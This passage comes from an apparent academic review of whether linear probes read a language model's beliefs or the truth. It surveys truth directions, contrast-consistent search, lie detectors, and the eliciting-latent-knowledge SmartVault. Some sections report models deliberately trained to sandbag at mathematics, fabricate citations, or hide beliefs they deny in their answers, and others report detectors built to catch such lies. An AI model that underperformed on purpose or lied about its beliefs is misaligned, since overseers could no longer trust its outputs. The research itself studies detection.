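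The probe's score is *t* times the sum of *w* · *g* and *w* · *q* for plain statements, and *t* times their difference for negated ones. Training on plain statements favors a large sum but doesn't constrain the difference. For example, if one probe has *w* · *g* = 3 and *w* · *q* = 2, and another has *w* · *g* = 2 and *w* · *q* = 3, both give +5 to true plain statements and −5 to false ones. But the first gives true negated statements +1, which is barely right, and the second gives them −1, which is wrong. So two probes that are equally good on plain statements can do slightly better or slightly worse than chance on negated ones.

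Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. In LLaMA3-8B, *g* had an AUROC close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. The AUROC of *q* was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma and Mistral families and in LLaMA2-13B. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which was in the training data.

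Their explanation probably applies to Levinstein and Herrmann's results too, but it doesn't obviously account for all of them. Training on negated statements should push a probe towards *g*, yet the rebuilt classifier scored only 53 to 60 per cent on negated facts even when its training data included some. The experiments differ in ways that might matter. Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model and a nonlinear classifier. They also used the last few layers, whereas Bürger and colleagues found true and false statements furthest apart at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and Azaria and Mitchell had their best results for Llama 2 at the middle layer.

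Finding *g* rules out one rival, the property of being true and containing no negation. It does little to rule out the others, because the statements that Bürger and colleagues used to find *g* are mostly uncontroversial. *g* could be a direction for truth, common belief or what textbooks say. They also report that their classifier was 94 per cent accurate at detecting lies that models told after some preliminary text set the scene. This is good evidence that the classifier does not simply follow what a model writes. It doesn't separate truth from belief, since a false statement counts as a lie only if the model has the right answer, and in that case truth and the model's belief agree.

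### Dependence on earlier sentences

A truth probe's reading also depends on the text before the sentence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions. One question asks in which month New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the text then says that a given answer, such as June, is correct or incorrect. Some versions included relevant premises before the answer, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. Others included unrelated premises, or the relevant ones with their letters replaced by random characters.

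One of their probes for Llama 2 7b, a logistic regression trained without premises, gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premises came first. The average was 0.78 after premises that supported an answer and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. A believer should respond to evidence this way, but random characters moved the probe's readings 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, on average, and unrelated premises moved them 0.90 times as much. Training a probe on texts that included premises cut these figures to between 0.5 and 0.6, which is still a large effect for irrelevant text.

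A belief that changed whenever someone typed nonsense would be strange. The result may mean that the model's own estimate is unstable, or that the probe also picks up a feature such as how well a sentence fits the text before it. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

Schouten and colleagues did find evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. When they shifted the hidden states of the premises along the probe's direction, towards falsity, the probe's readings for conclusions that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. This goes further than changing a model's answer to a true-or-false question, because it affects an inference from one sentence to another. However, they used the same direction to change the premises and to measure the conclusions, so the experiment would not show whether that direction stands for something other than truth.

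Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved on the original classifier without settling what it detects. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, choosing the best layer on the original statements and then applying the classifier to transformed versions of them. It concluded that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance. If that is right, solving the problem with "not" has not made probes robust to other changes of wording.

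*LUMOS* (2026) still uses the classifier, applying it to multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows. It attaches each of the four possible answers to the question, scores the four texts, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Ranking the answers avoids the need to choose a cut-off. The claim is also more modest than Azaria and Mitchell's, because a test of knowledge only needs to identify the correct answers a model has. When a wrong answer scores highest, the procedure does not establish that the model believes it.

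### A mixed content or a mistaken model

A direction might be high for true sentences and also for the false sentence "Humans have exactly five senses". As with the tag on "Bats are blind", either the direction represents something like common belief and is right, or it represents truth and the model is wrong.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss this choice in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue addressed to researchers in interpretability, who study what goes on inside neural networks. These researchers often look for a direction that is high exactly when some feature, such as a horse, is present. If the direction is also high for cows at night, they tend to conclude that it has several meanings. But the direction could simply mean *horse*, and the network could sometimes mistake a cow for one. In Wentworth's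 example, a network that cleans up noisy pictures might take a cow in a dark picture for a horse and fill in the details of a horse.

Correlation can't distinguish the two cases, because a complete record of when the direction is high would be the same in both. A researcher who looked only for a direction that was never wrong might reject the network's real horse direction because it sometimes makes mistakes. Similarly, training on correct labels penalises a classifier for reading the network's beliefs accurately when those beliefs are false.

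Like Dretske, Wentworth and Petersen offer an answer based on function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why evolution preserved them. A direction might likewise have the function of representing horses because training shaped it to respond to horses. Researchers would then have to study what training selected for, as well as what the finished network does. Wentworth presents this only as one possible approach.

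One commenter raised an objection like Fodor's to Dretske. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against responding to one, so past selection doesn't make the response a malfunction. The commenter suggested looking at future selection instead, so that if a friend points out the cow's horns and the person's brain stops responding to such cows, the earlier response counts as an error.

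Another commenter thought that function was unnecessary, because the network's predictions would show whether it had made a mistake. Suppose someone sees the animal in the dark and thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely. Then her state may mean *horse or cow at night*. But if she is sure that a torch will show a horse, and it shows a cow, she was wrong.

This reply works well for the picture network, since one can compare the details it fills in with the real cow. It could also help with truth probes. A model that took the sentence about five senses to be true might predict that a blindfolded person on a slowly tilting board could not tell which way was up. A model that only represented that most people accept the sentence could still predict that the person would feel the tilt. These predictions differ even though the probe gives the original sentence the same score.

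The reply is less convincing for a model whose only task is to predict text. As Petersen points out, a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next tokens well. If most texts repeated a misconception and its consequences, a model that repeated them too would make no bad predictions about text. We can call it wrong only if we treat its output as a prediction about the world, and whether we may do so is part of the dispute.

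A further comment distinguishes misrepresentation by the model from mismeasurement by the researcher. The model's real direction for cats might never respond to raccoons, but a researcher's imperfect method might extract one that does. Similarly, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier could have failed on negated sentences because the model was confused, but the work of Bürger and colleagues makes it more likely that the model's hidden states separated truth from negation and the classifier mixed them together.

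### Human beliefs or the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies *teleosemantics* to language models. On these theories, a state's content depends on its function, which it usually acquired through a history of selection. The paper argues that the hidden states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs that people express in text and in their ratings of a model's answers. It adds that a system may not need to represent the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

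If this is right, a truth direction in a fine-tuned model represents what people believe to be true. A high reading for the sentence about five senses would then be correct as long as people believe the sentence, and the model would not have made a mistake about human biology. The direction could be wrong only about what people believe.

Marks and Tegmark's negated statements don't refute the claim about pre-trained models. They rule out a direction that tracks how likely a particular sentence is, but the statistics of a large body of text contain much more than that. Bürger and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B already has the two directions before fine-tuning, which is also compatible with the claim. On the paper's account, fine-tuning would change what the directions represent but wouldn't have to create them.

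The claim about fine-tuned models answers a question that Hofweber and colleagues left open, whether the states' function is to match the facts or the raters' opinions. Raters mostly believe an answer because it is true, so both the opinion and the fact help to explain why training preserved a direction, and choosing between them is as hard as it was for the bacterium's magnet. More is needed to show that the direction represents the raters' opinions and not the facts. The case for the facts is stronger where no rater's opinion is involved, as when developers automatically reward a model for writing a program that runs correctly. But those rewards concern programs, and it is unclear whether they would give a function to a direction that separates sentences about cities and senses.

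## Labels taken from the model instead of the world

Several groups have tried to train or test probes without assuming that the model believes what is true. Some train probes without labels, and others take the labels from the model's answers or written reasoning. Such a probe could in principle detect a false belief, but whether it does depends partly on whether the researchers kept any false beliefs among their test items.

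### Training without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from a logical property of truth instead of examples of true sentences. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. The paper's method, *contrast-consistent search*, writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the model computes a hidden state for each version. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the last word is the easier difference to find. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions.

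They then fitted a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training uses no labels. It makes the average of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

as small as possible over all the questions. The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by giving everything a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives both 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25.

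Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, those of UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83. They took this as a sign of *latent knowledge*, information that a model contains but does not output. A footnote weakens the result a little, because correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the drop may come from the unusual prompt and not from imitation of the errors.

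In terms of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, contrast-consistent search trains for coherence instead of accuracy. This helps in finding false beliefs, because a probe is not penalized for reporting a false belief that the model holds coherently, such as that Bissau is in Congo. Training on correct labels favoured a probe that detects truth over one that reads the model's beliefs. Contrast-consistent search favours neither, but it also fails to distinguish them from many other probes.

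### What else satisfies the two terms

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring both terms to zero. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the feature (for example, an even number of letters) and 0 for the rest, and let the probe give *h* to the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* to the "No" version. The first term is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the second is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

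A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that sorts the questions in any other way. The conversion replaces each of the probe's probabilities with one minus itself wherever the two sortings disagree. The penalty stays the same provided the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike, and Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the original formula to make it do so.

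These proofs show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice on three models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In one experiment, Chinchilla read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", with "Banana" added at random to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly into Banana and Shed. Such a probe must use a feature that depends on the added word and the answer together, because it has to give the "positive" and "negative" versions of a prompt opposite verdicts even though the added word is the same in both. Chinchilla's hidden states evidently contain such a feature.

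A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end. A third experiment avoids this problem. Its prompts contained examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and got every topic right except companies, because she disliked capitalism. On a new text about a company, which Alice had not sorted, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, though these probes did well on the other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points.

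Alice's opinions are a problem for the approach because they are as coherent as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical requirements would not help, because a program that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people, and those beliefs are mostly logically consistent too. Burns has suggested that a model will have only a few features that are consistent in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Even if it were, researchers would need something other than consistency to choose from it, such as evidence about which feature the model relies on when it gives its own answers.

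The consistency term also seems to have contributed little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that a much simpler method, which takes the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" versions vary most, scored 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The paired prompts probably explain most of the success, because truth is often the most prominent difference left within a pair once the effect of the last word is removed.

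### Choosing which end is true

Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves both terms unchanged. Giving "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 also gives a loss of 0.05, so training finds a direction without determining which end stands for truth. Burns and colleagues tried both orientations and kept the one that was more accurate on the test set. This choice uses labels, though only to answer a single yes-or-no question. A probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions would score about 52 per cent after this choice instead of 50.

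For belief, the choice means assuming that the model is right more often than wrong on the test questions. This is the weakest form of the accuracy condition, and few people would object to it on ordinary questions. But the assumption fails on a set made up mostly of diagnostic items. Suppose that researchers test a probe on 100 popular misconceptions and that the model's beliefs are right about 40 of them. A probe that read those beliefs perfectly would score 40 per cent, and its reverse would score 60 per cent. The procedure would keep the reverse, which misreports all 100 beliefs. To avoid a similar problem in the experiment with Alice and the companies, Farquhar and colleagues chose the direction using only the other topics.

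Burns and colleagues mention that sentences joined with "and" could in principle show which end of the direction is true, without any labels. The reasoning is presumably that "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so the end where joined sentences collect should be the false one. A probe fitted this way would not assume anything about how often the model is right, but it would still need some protection against tracking Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

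Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) aims to remove distracting features first, but notes that the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks contrast-consistent search three years after it appeared. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes it among the earlier methods it compares, with a random probe as the floor and a probe trained on labels as the ceiling. The label-free probes in that study still needed a separate step to decide whether a high score meant true or false.

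### Statements on which the model has no view

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept labels but changed what some of them meant, defining truth and falsehood relative to what a model learned in training. A statement is true for the model if that knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly enough, and *neither* if both fall short. With a threshold of 0.8 for both, a statement that the model's knowledge makes 60 per cent probable is *neither*.

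People usually can't check what a model's training text contained, so the paper uses statements about invented things that the text could not have contained, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Its three datasets, on cities, medicines and word meanings, hold 6,252 such statements and 16,403 ordinary true and false ones. The statements about invented things are labeled "neither", and this is the only class whose labels depend on what the model could have learned instead of on a reference book.

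Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also do not assume that the last token carries the whole signal. The first stage of their probe looks at every token of a sentence and picks out the few that best distinguish, say, true statements from all the others, and a later stage fits a linear classifier to those tokens. This gives three classifiers, for true, false and neither, and a final formula turns their scores into three probabilities. They tested the probe on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary true-or-false probes, even with an added rule for uncertain cases, often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false. The three-way probe made this mistake much less often and also generalized better to unfamiliar topics.

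They also found that the three-way probe's directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, scoring 1.93 on a scale where 1 means that the two lie along a single line and 2 means that they are entirely independent. To test whether a direction affects the model's output, they shifted hidden states along it just before the informative word and compared the change in the probability of the correct word with the change for a random word. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the three-way probe's truth direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' direction, and 0.16 for the difference of means.

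Their labels for "true" and "false", however, still come from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary, so the circularity remains for those two classes. The test of the directions also counts an increase in the probability of the *correct* word as success. Some of the true statements are obscure, such as the claim that the compound PR-104 is a treatment for tumours. A model with 3 billion parameters may well have no belief about PR-104, in which case the statement should be labelled "neither" under the study's own definition.

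The third class raises a smaller doubt. Unlike "Riga", "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters, so a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar names without detecting that the model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say the invented statements need further validation and suggest using more natural examples, such as statements about events after a model's training ended.

### The model's answers as labels

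Labels can instead come from asking the model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's *default belief* as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They asked the assistant each question five times, then had three models play 15 characters who deny plain facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if it suits the character.

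This definition allows a default belief to be false. If the assistant said five times out of five that people have exactly five senses, that would be its default belief, and a character who said "six" would be lying. But von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted answer. They say they wanted to test whether lie detectors can recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. That is a sensible reason for a study of lying, but it means that the default belief and the truth are the same on every remaining question.

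The dataset has 8,916 answers, two from each of three models to each of 1,486 questions. None of the questions is a diagnostic item, so the labels "true" and "what the assistant believes" are perfectly aliased, in Jayabahu's term, which means the dataset can't be used to tell them apart.

The study does separate truth from obedience to the prompt. In one test, the model was told to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round ones, so "(13)" was right and "[11]" was wrong but obedient. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test, so they seem to have been following obedience more than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe, adding training examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, and it scored 1. It also scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B when true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, where three earlier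 probes did worse than chance. This shows that the new probe doesn't simply follow the character. But its training labels were factual correctness, and it would get the same score whether it followed the assistant's beliefs or the facts.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, came closer to keeping the diagnostic items. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing them false, and note that such a statement can be true. Suppose a faulty tool reports that a test failed when it passed. If a model reads the report and tells the user that the test passed, it has said something true that it presumably believes to be false.

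In one of their evaluations, they asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question if all ten answers gave the same letter. The letter didn't have to be correct, so questions the model consistently got wrong could stay in. They then gave the model an answer key as a hint, which made it switch answers on some attempts but not others. An answer counted as deceptive if it differed from the model's original answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and the probe scored the reply. With between 197 and 601 questions per model, their most powerful probe achieved near-maximum scores on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters.

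If the model's original answer was wrong and the key moved it to the right one, a truth detector and a belief reader should disagree about the new answer. These items are therefore diagnostic, and their labels come from the model. But the headline scores pool them with ordinary questions, so they do not show how the probe did on these items alone. If the key was still in the probe's input, the probe could also have been detecting whether the answer matched the key, rather than any belief about the subject of the question. On the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting or denying the influence scored about as well as the probe.

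Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore avoid assuming that the model believes the truth. They assume that it believes what it says ten times out of ten under no pressure, much as Ren and colleagues did. This is reasonable for most subjects, but it rules out any belief that the model conceals even without pressure.

Another of their evaluations again takes its labels from the world, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known for giving false answers. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged which answers were false, and those counted as lies. All four of their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But if a model had learned only the official version of some event, its false answer would be an honest mistake and the label "lie" would be wrong.

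### Beliefs in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another source of labels. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) wanted to test lie detectors on models that researchers had trained to lie. They noticed that a model trained to say that the sky is green might not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or might produce the sentence as a reflex. They examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

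Cooney and colleagues recognized that they could not fully avoid circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. They chose the models' written reasoning as that setting. They trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some treat every user as female, or every user as male. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, or make up citations on AI safety. Each model mentions this behavior in its reasoning and denies it in its answer.

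To make such a model, they described the secret in a prompt and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited the responses to make them more consistent. They then removed the prompt and trained the base model on the edited responses, including the reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues verified the beliefs in two ways. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because they had trained the models on this kind of reasoning, however, it might not reflect what the models compute. So they also gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks where the belief was relevant but was not the topic. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Gender models built on the older Qwen followed the trained belief in 60 per cent of cases, and those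 built on the newer one did so in 78 per cent. On 94 per cent of the new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. The researchers did not expect 100 per cent, since a model can often complete such tasks acceptably without using the belief.

The gender models are particularly useful for separating belief from truth, because no fact makes it true that the imaginary user is a woman. A reference book therefore cannot supply the label. The mathematics models correctly believe that they underperform, so belief and truth coincide again, although this truth is about the model and not the world outside it.

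Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The Apollo probe is a linear probe fitted to statements that a model read under instructions to be honest or dishonest. For their own *Did-You-Lie* probe, they ask the model whether it lied and read the hidden state at its "yes" or "no". For the third detector, they ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and look for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies. The fourth is a separate language model that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning. The table gives median scores for the first three, on models instructed to lie and on the 13 trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.5.

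| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but its balanced accuracy is not. Part of the problem is therefore the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary chat text. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when a model got the gender secret from a prompt instead of from training, which suggests that training made that lie harder to detect.

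The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, by far the best result. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact, because they kept only responses in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, which favours any detector that reads it. Suppose a model acts on a hidden belief in 100 responses and mentions it in 60. The test would contain only those 60, so a high score would not show how well the detector works on the other 40. The filter removes silent beliefs from the test, just as discarding disagreements removes false ones.

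Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven of these secrets and one new one, using the newer Qwen. Their training data, 163,016 conversations labeled for knowing falsehoods, was far larger and more varied. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight secrets, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender secrets, and only 0.63 for the secret about mathematics.

They concluded that the label, not the probe, was probably at fault in this last case, because when asked with no relevant context, the model may not believe that it underperforms. Yet the earlier study found its strongest evidence of belief, at 94 per cent, for this same secret. Both findings could be right if the model has the belief when solving a mathematics problem but not when answering a general question about itself. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the underperformance,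 which supports this explanation.

Explaining a probe's failure by doubting that the model held the belief is risky, because if every failure is explained this way, the probe can never be shown to be wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for other evidence by consulting *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. An oracle is not trained on the probe's labels, so it can contradict the probe. But it reads the same hidden states, and if those misled the probe, they might also mislead the oracle.

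## The diamond in the vault and the "quirky" models: knowledge and belief in eliciting latent knowledge

A model may work out something that it never mentions and that people cannot check. Neither people nor the model's answers and written reasoning then provide a ground-truth label for it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treated this as a central problem in making powerful AI systems safe and asked how to train a system to report what it knows. They wrote mostly about knowledge and seldom about belief, a choice that matters when the system is wrong.

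### The vault and the two reporters

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has too many moving parts for its owner to operate by hand, so an AI system does. The main part of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the video from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system considers many sequences, people judge how good the predicted videos look, and the system chooses a sequence whose video looks good to them.

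A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. One sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond after putting a picture of it in front of the camera. Another might replace the diamond with a fake. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want the owner to have to keep adding them to guard against the vault's own system.

They proposed adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple situations in which they could tell what had happened, and hope that it also answered honestly in situations they could not follow.

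At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by assuming that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables connected by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The *direct translator* looks up the points in the predictor's network and converts them into the person's terms. The *human simulator* ignores most of what the predictor has inferred. It infers from the actions and the video what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

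If people labelled every simple situation correctly, the two reporters would give the same answers, so training would favour neither. If people made mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it would copy the mistakes. This resembles the problem Farquhar and colleagues later demonstrated with Alice's opinions, except that here the opinions are the labellers'.

Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose someone operates the vault by hand, deceives people watching the video, and then labels what really happened. Those labels would penalise a reporter that copied the watchers. But a reporter could simulate a very careful person who checked for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training and still miss a trick that depended on physics no human understood.

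Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising complicated reporters, since a translator might need only a dictionary while a simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor's network while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the simulator. They found a possible failure for each of their other proposals too, though they thought several were worth pursuing.

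### When the predictor is wrong

So far the predictor has been right about the diamond. But it could be mistaken, and then its best estimate of the vault's state would differ from the true state. In the following four situations, the video shows a diamond on its pedestal and the predictor correctly predicts that video.

| What happened | Is the diamond in the vault? | Predictor's estimate, and the direct translator's answer | A viewer's conclusion, and the human simulator's answer |
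|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing. | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief put a picture in front of the camera and took the diamond, and the predictor worked this out. | no | no | yes |
| A thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy, which also fooled the predictor. | no | yes | yes |
| A thief planned to use a picture but lost his nerve, and the predictor wrongly estimated that he had gone through with it. | yes | no | yes |

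The direct translator and the human simulator each match the true state of the vault in two of the four situations. The translator matches the predictor's estimate in all four, and the simulator in two. The translator has therefore done its job perfectly, even though its reports in the last two situations are false. A method that scored reporters on truth alone would count those two reports as failures.

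Christiano and colleagues briefly mention cases like the glass copy, writing that if an operator's trick fools the AI too, the direct translator "would also get dinged for answering incorrectly". They regard this as a drawback of training, but it doesn't affect the choice between the two reporters, since the simulator is penalized equally. The case of the thief who lost his nerve is a worse problem, because a person who correctly labelled that video "yes" would be rewarding the simulator for disagreeing with the predictor.

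They devote an appendix to reducing errors in the labels, perhaps to one in a billion. Their ideas include asking an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and checking or discarding the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. This would help with false labels, but when the predictor is mistaken, a true label has the same effect on the translator as a false one, and more careful labelling would not remove that effect.

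The reporter is useful because it draws on what the predictor has worked out. Someone guarding a diamond may reasonably want the truth, whatever the predictor thinks, and she would be glad of a reporter that somehow corrected the predictor's mistakes. But where neither people nor the predictor can tell what happened, the most she can expect is a reporter that passes on the predictor's best estimate. The honest way to seek knowledge is to ask for the predictor's beliefs and accept that a few may be false.

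### What the reporter can say

A reporter also has to express the predictor's estimate in terms that people understand, even if the predictor uses different ones. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions that already make sense to the person asking. They don't require the AI to explain new concepts, and they allow it to attribute an event to chance if people have no concepts for it.

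One of their examples is an AI that represents flu as the result of viruses, while the people using it believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air. In their view, if ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real makes guests fall ill together and the users call it "miasma". If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should not say that miasma was present, even though the users would probably infer that it was. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that they would not use such a case as evidence against a method.

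In this example the reporter's answer can differ from both the truth and the predictor's estimate. Viruses made the guests ill, and the predictor represents this correctly, but the reporter's best available answer is that miasma was present, which is false if "miasma" is taken literally. A person who checked that answer against a medical textbook would find an error that came from neither the predictor nor the translation.

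### What "knows" means

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must know about the tampered camera, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing what was really happening. This is convincing if the camera would have shown something different without the tampering, such as a thief lifting the diamond off its pedestal, because the predictor must then have taken the tampering into account. It is less convincing if the diamond would have appeared on the video anyway, because a predictor that did not take the tampering into account would have made the same prediction.

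They do not offer a formal definition of knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgement. But they list features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave:

- the question is about something definite in the world, and the two answers are very different;
- the thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand;
- the AI understands how people use the relevant words;
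- the thing matters to the AI's training task, so that different outputs would have been best if it had been different;
- some feature of the AI's computation correlates robustly with it, and this correlation improves the AI's performance;
- on the occasion in question, the same feature led to outputs that did better, given that the unspoken answer was right, than they would have done if the answer the AI gave had been right.

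The correlation and its effect on performance are close to Harding's criteria of information and use. A robust correlation can have exceptions, so a feature could meet these two requirements and sometimes be wrong. The last item on the list rules out error on the occasion in question, because it requires the unspoken answer to be right. The list could otherwise describe a belief, but this item makes it describe something closer to knowledge, which is factive.

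This affects what counts as solving the problem. Christiano and colleagues want a system that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. In the case of the thief who lost his nerve, a reporter that says "yes, the diamond is there" contradicts the predictor's estimate that the diamond has gone. But the predictor cannot *know* that "no" is the better answer, because the diamond is still there. If we read "knows" strictly, this reporter has not failed, although it has not conveyed the predictor's estimate. Christiano and colleagues could easily add such cases to their list, since they say that it does not give necessary conditions for knowledge. They were looking for clear failures and expected to find plenty without settling the definition.

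Other sources use both "knowledge" and "belief." *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, describes the difficulty as having no sure way to understand the *beliefs* of the systems people train. The same sentence raises a concern about systems that *know* things people don't. Both words fit when the systems are right.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues sketch why a translation should exist. The predictor's network and the person's network both make good predictions, presumably because each corresponds to reality in some way. A translator could go from a variable in the predictor's network to whatever it corresponds to in reality, and from there to the person's concept. On this picture the predictor can be wrong, because the variable for a place in the vault still stands for that place when its value is false.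 Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify the translation and no general argument that it exists. Theories of content like Dretske's and Fodor's try to explain this kind of correspondence, and they have run into difficulties.

### Information is not enough

In the series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, in physical terms, for knowledge to build up in one part of a closed system. He concludes that an increase in mutual information, the measure that Harding and Yetman apply to hidden states, is not sufficient.

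Suppose a computer inside a shipping container scans the container's contents with a camera, finds a certain object and records its location. If we repeated this many times with the object in different places, the state of the computer's memory would vary with the object's location, so the two would share mutual information. But light from the object also hits the computer's metal case and moves a few of its electrons. The case's atoms therefore also carry information about where the object is, yet nobody would say that the case knows. Flint thinks knowledge also requires the information to be accessible and useful for something.

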